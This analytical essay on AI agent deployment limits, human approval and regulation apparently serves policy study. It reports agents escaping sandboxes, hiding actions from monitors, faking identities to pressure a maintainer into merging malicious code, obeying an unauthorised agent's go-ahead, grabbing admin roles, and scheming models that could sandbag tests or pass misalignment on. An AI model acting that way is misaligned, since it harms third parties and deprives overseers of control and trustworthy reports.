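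OpenAI ended that 11-day pause on 1 October, when it restarted training and internal use of its frontier models, and announced this on 23 October. It now bars internet access during that training. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no trivial way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

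This was a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it showed that OpenAI's defences still had serious ones two months after the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, separately reported new vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

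A pause is an extreme deployment limit, because an agent that isn't running can do nothing. OpenAI could sustain a pause for 11 days. A power company that depended on an agent to balance its grid might not be able to switch it off even for an afternoon, so it would have to rely on limits that work while the agent is running.

The developers also used intrinsic measures alongside extrinsic ones. OpenAI is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, and to stay within their permissions on long jobs. Anthropic plans more training on the behaviour that Mythos 5 showed. OpenAI's later statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes a combination of sandboxes during research with alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start using a model. The company also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including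 defending against other models. If that happens, the strength of an extrinsic limit will depend partly on the capabilities and propensities of the model guarding it.

### Persuading people to widen access

Stix and colleagues warn that an agent might also get past a limit by manipulating its users into widening its access. The limit would still work as designed, but the person in charge of it would have loosened it.

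The AISI incident included an attempt of this kind, aimed at a stranger rather than a user. An agent running on Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project, then created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI said it had not previously seen agents try to manipulate real people in this way, and that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

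One refusal by one alert person is weak evidence that people in general would refuse. If an employee wrongly approves only one in 200 harmful requests and judges each independently, an agent that makes 100 such requests has about a 39% chance of getting at least one approved. Tired employees probably do worse. This risk is a good reason to stop an assistant from requesting more access, as the setting in the inbox example did. But neither that setting nor training the deployer's staff would have protected the maintainer, who had no part in the deployment and no control over the agent's permissions.

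An agent can also accept permission from someone who has no right to give it. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent paused after writing in its reasoning that running code on the company's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. If a permission is only a message, an agent may not be able to tell whether it comes from its principal, or may not check. An enforced limit could avoid this by requiring approval through a channel that other agents cannot write to.

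### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be measurements of *q* for well-built limits across models of different strengths. Testers could put each model in the same restricted environment, tell it to try to escape, and publish the number of attempts and escapes. If the escape rate stayed close to zero as the models improved, Apollo could reasonably treat the maximum loss as a property of the setting. If each new model escaped more often until engineers repaired the barrier, policymakers would need capability tests to know how long they could trust a limit.

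Testing the limit should be easier than measuring how often a model misbehaves unprompted. In the refund example, failures of the limit account for more than half of the expected loss once *q* exceeds about 0.6%. Testers would need about 480 independent attempts without an escape to be 95% confident that *q* is below that level, compared with roughly 120,000 trials to establish that misbehaviour is rarer than one in 40,000. They can also instruct the model to attack the limit instead of waiting for it to do so. A model that deliberately held back could still invalidate the result, and the test would have to include several agents working together, since the July attack developed that way.

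Researchers could test persuasion with a randomised trial in which employees receive requests for extra access from people and AI models, including a few they should refuse. The trial would show whether stronger models get more improper approvals, and whether training or a second approver reduces them. A deployer could then include human error in *q* instead of assuming that an approval step always works.

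Outside reviewers would need to repeat the escape tests after each major model release and after each round of repairs. If METR and Redwood could confirm that OpenAI's fixes held against a newer model, a regulator would learn much more than from OpenAI's own statement that it had made them.

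## Whether deployment limits would be adopted and kept

Even a limit that no agent can escape is useless if nobody installs it or someone later removes it. People often have a reason to remove limits, because restricting what a system may do also restricts what they can use it for.

### What a limit costs

Suppose returns pile up at the refund shop after Christmas and customers complain about the wait. To clear the backlog, the manager raises the agent's limit from 500 refunds a day to 2,000, which means the agent can now lose up to £100,000 a day instead of £25,000. By March the backlog is gone, but nobody remembers to lower the limit.

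Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the choices facing users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A sandbox is safe, but someone has to configure it for each new capability. Asking users to approve each command takes less setup, but they tire of it and stop paying attention. They can also turn off all the prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

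The right policy depends on why a firm has not restricted its agent. A deadline may be enough if the firm has only put it off, but a firm that would lose valuable work has reason to resist a rule.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues expect the usefulness lost to deployment limits to matter more as AI systems become more capable and wide access becomes more valuable. Unless society handles this carefully, it will probably reach what the Playbook calls a *state of vulnerability*. In that state, at least one system is capable of causing Bounded or Strict loss of control, and it either has the access it needs or can get it by itself. A malfunction would then be enough to cause the loss of control.

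AI systems could gain risky levels of access by two routes. On the human-led route, people grant the access. They may misjudge the system, knowingly accept more risk in return for more useful work, or feel they have to keep up with a competitor. On the AI-led route, the system gets around its limits and gains access that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's agents did on a smaller scale before they attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research adds that the routes may combine. For example, a company might give an agent broad access to its network, where the agent finds a password that gives it access to the rest.

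The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* offers a more hopeful view of the human-led route, arguing that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, however capable it becomes. Stix and colleagues would presumably agree, since their first recommendation is to avoid the state of vulnerability, but they doubt that competing organisations will keep choosing restraint.

### From a possible malfunction to an eventual disaster

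Stix and colleagues also argue that a society in this state would very probably lose control in the end:

1. To avoid loss of control for good, every system in this position would have to work without a malfunction for its whole service life.
2. Even perfect alignment would not prevent pure malfunctions, which people often discover only after they happen.
3. Nobody can therefore show in advance that loss of control will never occur.
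4. As a precaution, society should assume that it eventually will.

The first step is too strong, because most malfunctions would not cause loss of control, even in a very powerful system. If the system running a power grid mislabels a chart, it has malfunctioned, but the power stays on. The risk depends on *h*, the probability per system per year of a malfunction that is serious enough to cause loss of control and that no safeguard stops. If *h* stays the same and each year is independent, the chance of at least one such malfunction in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

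| | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| One system, *h* of 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% |
| One system, *h* of 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 independent systems, *h* of 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

If *h* is constant, disaster eventually becomes almost certain, but for a single reliable system that could take tens of thousands of years. If *h* instead started at 1% and engineers halved it every year, the total risk would never exceed 2%. The last row is more worrying, because small risks add up across many systems. Stix and colleagues also regard every change in a system's capabilities or access as another "roll of the dice".

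The fourth step is a rule for cautious planning, not a prediction. If an engineer can't prove that a bridge will never collapse, it doesn't follow that the bridge will collapse. Stix and colleagues seem to accept this in practice, because they recommend using monitoring, emergency plans and other safeguards to hold off loss of control indefinitely, which would make little sense if disaster were certain.

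Their argument is therefore a good reason to keep the number of such systems small and *h* low, but it doesn't show that loss of control will happen. It is also more persuasive for a Bounded case, such as a long regional blackout, than for human extinction, which would presumably take a much rarer failure.

### What users allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence about the human-led route. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

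Trust probably grows with experience, but the comparison may exaggerate the effect. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise code, which people can test and undo, but interrupting an agent can't unsend an email.

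People also gave Claude longer stretches of work without waiting for a better model. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so growing trust may explain part of it. This fits the human-led route fairly well, although the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January and the typical turn still lasted only about 45 seconds.

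Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) by agents its customers had built. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. Claude made these estimates, and Anthropic found that it tended to overstate human involvement. People were involved in 87% of the actions in very simple tasks but only 67% of those in complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

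Even when people are involved, they may not check closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. A 97% approval rate might be fine if nearly all the requests are harmless. To test whether people would catch a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work and, in one prompt per session, replaced the real command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate was about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

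This is a problem for the office that relies on a person to approve each message from its inbox assistant. The experiment supports Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that people end up approving actions without real scrutiny, although the testers were not working on their own projects, and an employee about to email a real client might take more care. Users seem to look harder at bigger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. The office might therefore get better scrutiny by asking for approval only when a message has an attachment or goes to someone new.

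In auto mode, Anthropic replaced the approval prompts with a classifier that checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the trial, far more than users did. But after three blocks in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic says that business customers using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though the teams that adopted it may have been more productive anyway. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

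Auto mode only partly fits the Playbook's forecast. Agents got more freedom to act, partly to increase output, but users also got a limit that seems to work better than the one it replaced. Commercial pressure can lead companies to develop cheaper limits as well as to remove expensive ones.

### What firms allow

Many firms have apparently never adopted least privilege. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, a security company. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* adds that the other two-thirds relied on broad standing permissions, which some rarely or never reviewed.

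Other surveys had similar results. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations reported that an agent had exceeded its intended permissions. Many of those limits probably existed only as instructions or intentions, though a few agents may have broken through technical barriers. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a survey in which most respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require.

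The security companies Cequence and Zenity paid for the first and second of these surveys, respectively. Both sell products for such problems, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The survey results don't contradict Anthropic's figure of 80%, because an agent can have one safeguard and still have far more access than it needs.

The surveys suggest neglect more than the economic pressure that Stix and colleagues describe. If most firms still haven't removed access that their agents don't need, it is probably because of the work involved or because they wrongly believe somebody has already done it. A legal duty to review agents' access could help with both problems, and firms would have little reason to oppose it.

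Products could make the work easier, but their makers often say little about the limits they offer. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They found descriptions of sandboxing or similar isolation for nine agents and no description of any guardrails for nine others. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that run autonomously had none documented. The researchers relied on public information and developers' replies and did not test the products, so some may have safeguards that their makers never described.

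### Who can change the settings

Several organisations may share control of one agent. Suppose a firm builds a sales agent with HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products in the Index. OpenAI supplies the model. HubSpot provides the tools and by default requires approval for the agent's actions. The firm decides what the agent does and can let it start automatically and act without approval. As Staufer and colleagues point out, the platform can't anticipate every use, and the firm can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

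The company that chooses the default settings has more influence than this division suggests. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it changed how new Claude Code sessions ran for most individual subscribers and small teams. An administrator can set a different default for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off, and users can often switch modes with a keyboard shortcut, but many people never change a default. A regulator who wanted to protect ordinary offices could therefore start with the default settings of a few popular products and reserve inspections for power grids and banks.

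### When the developer is also the deployer

When a developer uses its own model in-house, the same company trains the model, sets its permissions, employs its users and checks whether they follow the rules. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this use *internal deployment* and expect the most advanced systems to be used this way first. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release.

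Companies have an unusually strong incentive to grant access in this setting. A model that can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, could help a company pull further ahead of its rivals. The company might even keep its best model to itself. Safeguards may also be weaker, since developers do some of their research with "helpful-only" models, which don't refuse harmful requests. And an AI system that helps to train its successor plausibly needs access to the company's code and a lot of computing power.

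In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* presented much of this as speculation because companies had published so little about what their internal systems could access. Anthropic has since disclosed a few examples of actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, Claude tried to delete training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In another, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic picked these examples to show auto mode's classifier working, but they also give some idea of what its internal agents might do without it.

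Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes how such access could lead to loss of control. The main danger is that a misaligned system helps build the next model and passes its misalignment on. The map assumes a highly capable system that works on AI research and is inclined to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue goals its developer doesn't share. It doesn't estimate how likely this combination is.

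Deployment limits are weakest when a company uses a research agent to build future models. Capability and the inclination to scheme are intrinsic factors, so the only condition left for deployment limits to change is the job itself. The company can confine the agent to one project and have an engineer review its code, but it can't remove the agent's influence over future models while using it to build them.

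*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that companies test for scheming before internal use, restrict who can use their most advanced systems, set up two bodies to oversee internal deployment, and share key information with government. These steps would probably help, but to follow them, companies would have to limit their own most valuable work.

Governments have few ways to check. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the main laws and bills as they stood in January 2026:

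- California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of internal use, but not the underlying test data, and includes no independent means of verification.
- New York's RAISE Act had similar gaps, although it requires developers to register.
- The European rules seem to cover much internal use, but they exempt systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.
- Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let officials request code and model weights, but they could not enforce it against a system that never left the company.

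By contrast, Kwon and Casper note, American nuclear regulators have inspectors on site who can see monitoring data in real time.

### Whether capability rules would last any longer

Apollo's supporters can reply that capability rules face the same pressure, and Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause is good evidence of this. A threshold that keeps a whole model off the market can cost its developer far more than a bank would lose by restricting one agent.

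The two kinds of rule would probably fail in different ways. Suppose 1,000 companies run high-stakes agents and 5% of them loosen an important limit in a given year. Those 50 companies' deployments become more dangerous, but the other 950 companies' do not. If a leading developer abandons a threshold, every deployment of its next model may become more dangerous at once. However, people noticed Anthropic's change because it publishes its policy and anyone can compare the versions, whereas nobody outside the 50 companies would know they had changed a setting. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring high-stakes deployers to report any increase in an agent's access.

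### What an inspector could verify

Some rules are much easier to check than others.

| Rule | What an inspector could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced limit | Try a forbidden action and see whether it fails | The firm changes the setting after the visit |
| Stated limit | Read the agent's instructions | The agent doesn't follow them |
| Human approval | Check that the agent waits for approval | The person approves without reading |
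| Capability threshold | Repeat the developer's tests | The model recognises the test, or the testers disagree about scoring |

An enforced limit is the easiest kind to check. If a firm says that its invoice assistant cannot run code on the payment server, an inspector with no expertise in AI could log in with the assistant's credentials and try to run some. The inspector would still need to see a record of changes to the settings and to visit without warning.

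Firms may find it harder to locate their agents than to test them. Okta, which sells access controls, surveyed more than 300 security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026*. Fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what they could reach or what they were authorised to do. Most respondents to the survey that Help Net Security reported also said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system. If an agent uses an employee's login, the firm's records may not show whether the agent or the employee took a given action.

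Human approval is easy to require and check, but the trial with paid testers suggests that it may do little. Anthropic argues that governments should not yet require people to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, though the company's evidence supports it. However, an inspector would struggle to judge whether monitoring is effective.

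Capability rules require far fewer inspection visits than deployment limits, because there are only a few leading developers. But the inspectors have to be specialists, and they need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Either kind of inspection inside an AI company depends on a legal right to enter. With that right, an inspector could check a research agent's access more reliably than its propensities. But Kwon and Casper expect companies to modify internal systems continuously, so the check would soon be out of date.

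### Evidence that would test the forecast

Researchers could test the human-led route by following the same deployments for several years, using access logs rather than surveys of managers to record what each agent could access and what its task required. The Playbook's forecast would look right if grid operators and banks widened access with every new model. It would look too pessimistic if they kept their limits while ordinary offices relaxed theirs, because the high-stakes deployments matter most.

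A regulator could test whether a rule helps by introducing it in stages. It might require least privilege at a randomly chosen half of the firms it supervises, then inspect all of them without notice a year later. If agents at the firms under the rule had much less unnecessary access, and those firms had not quietly restored it after the first inspection, that would be strong evidence that firms can keep to such a rule.

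For internal deployment, outside inspectors would need to compare a developer's reports with its access logs, including those from the weeks before a major release, when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest. Each time a model reached one of the developer's capability thresholds, they could also record whether the developer applied the safeguards it had promised or rewrote the threshold. With so few leading developers, it might take years to collect enough cases to say which kind of limit lasts longer.
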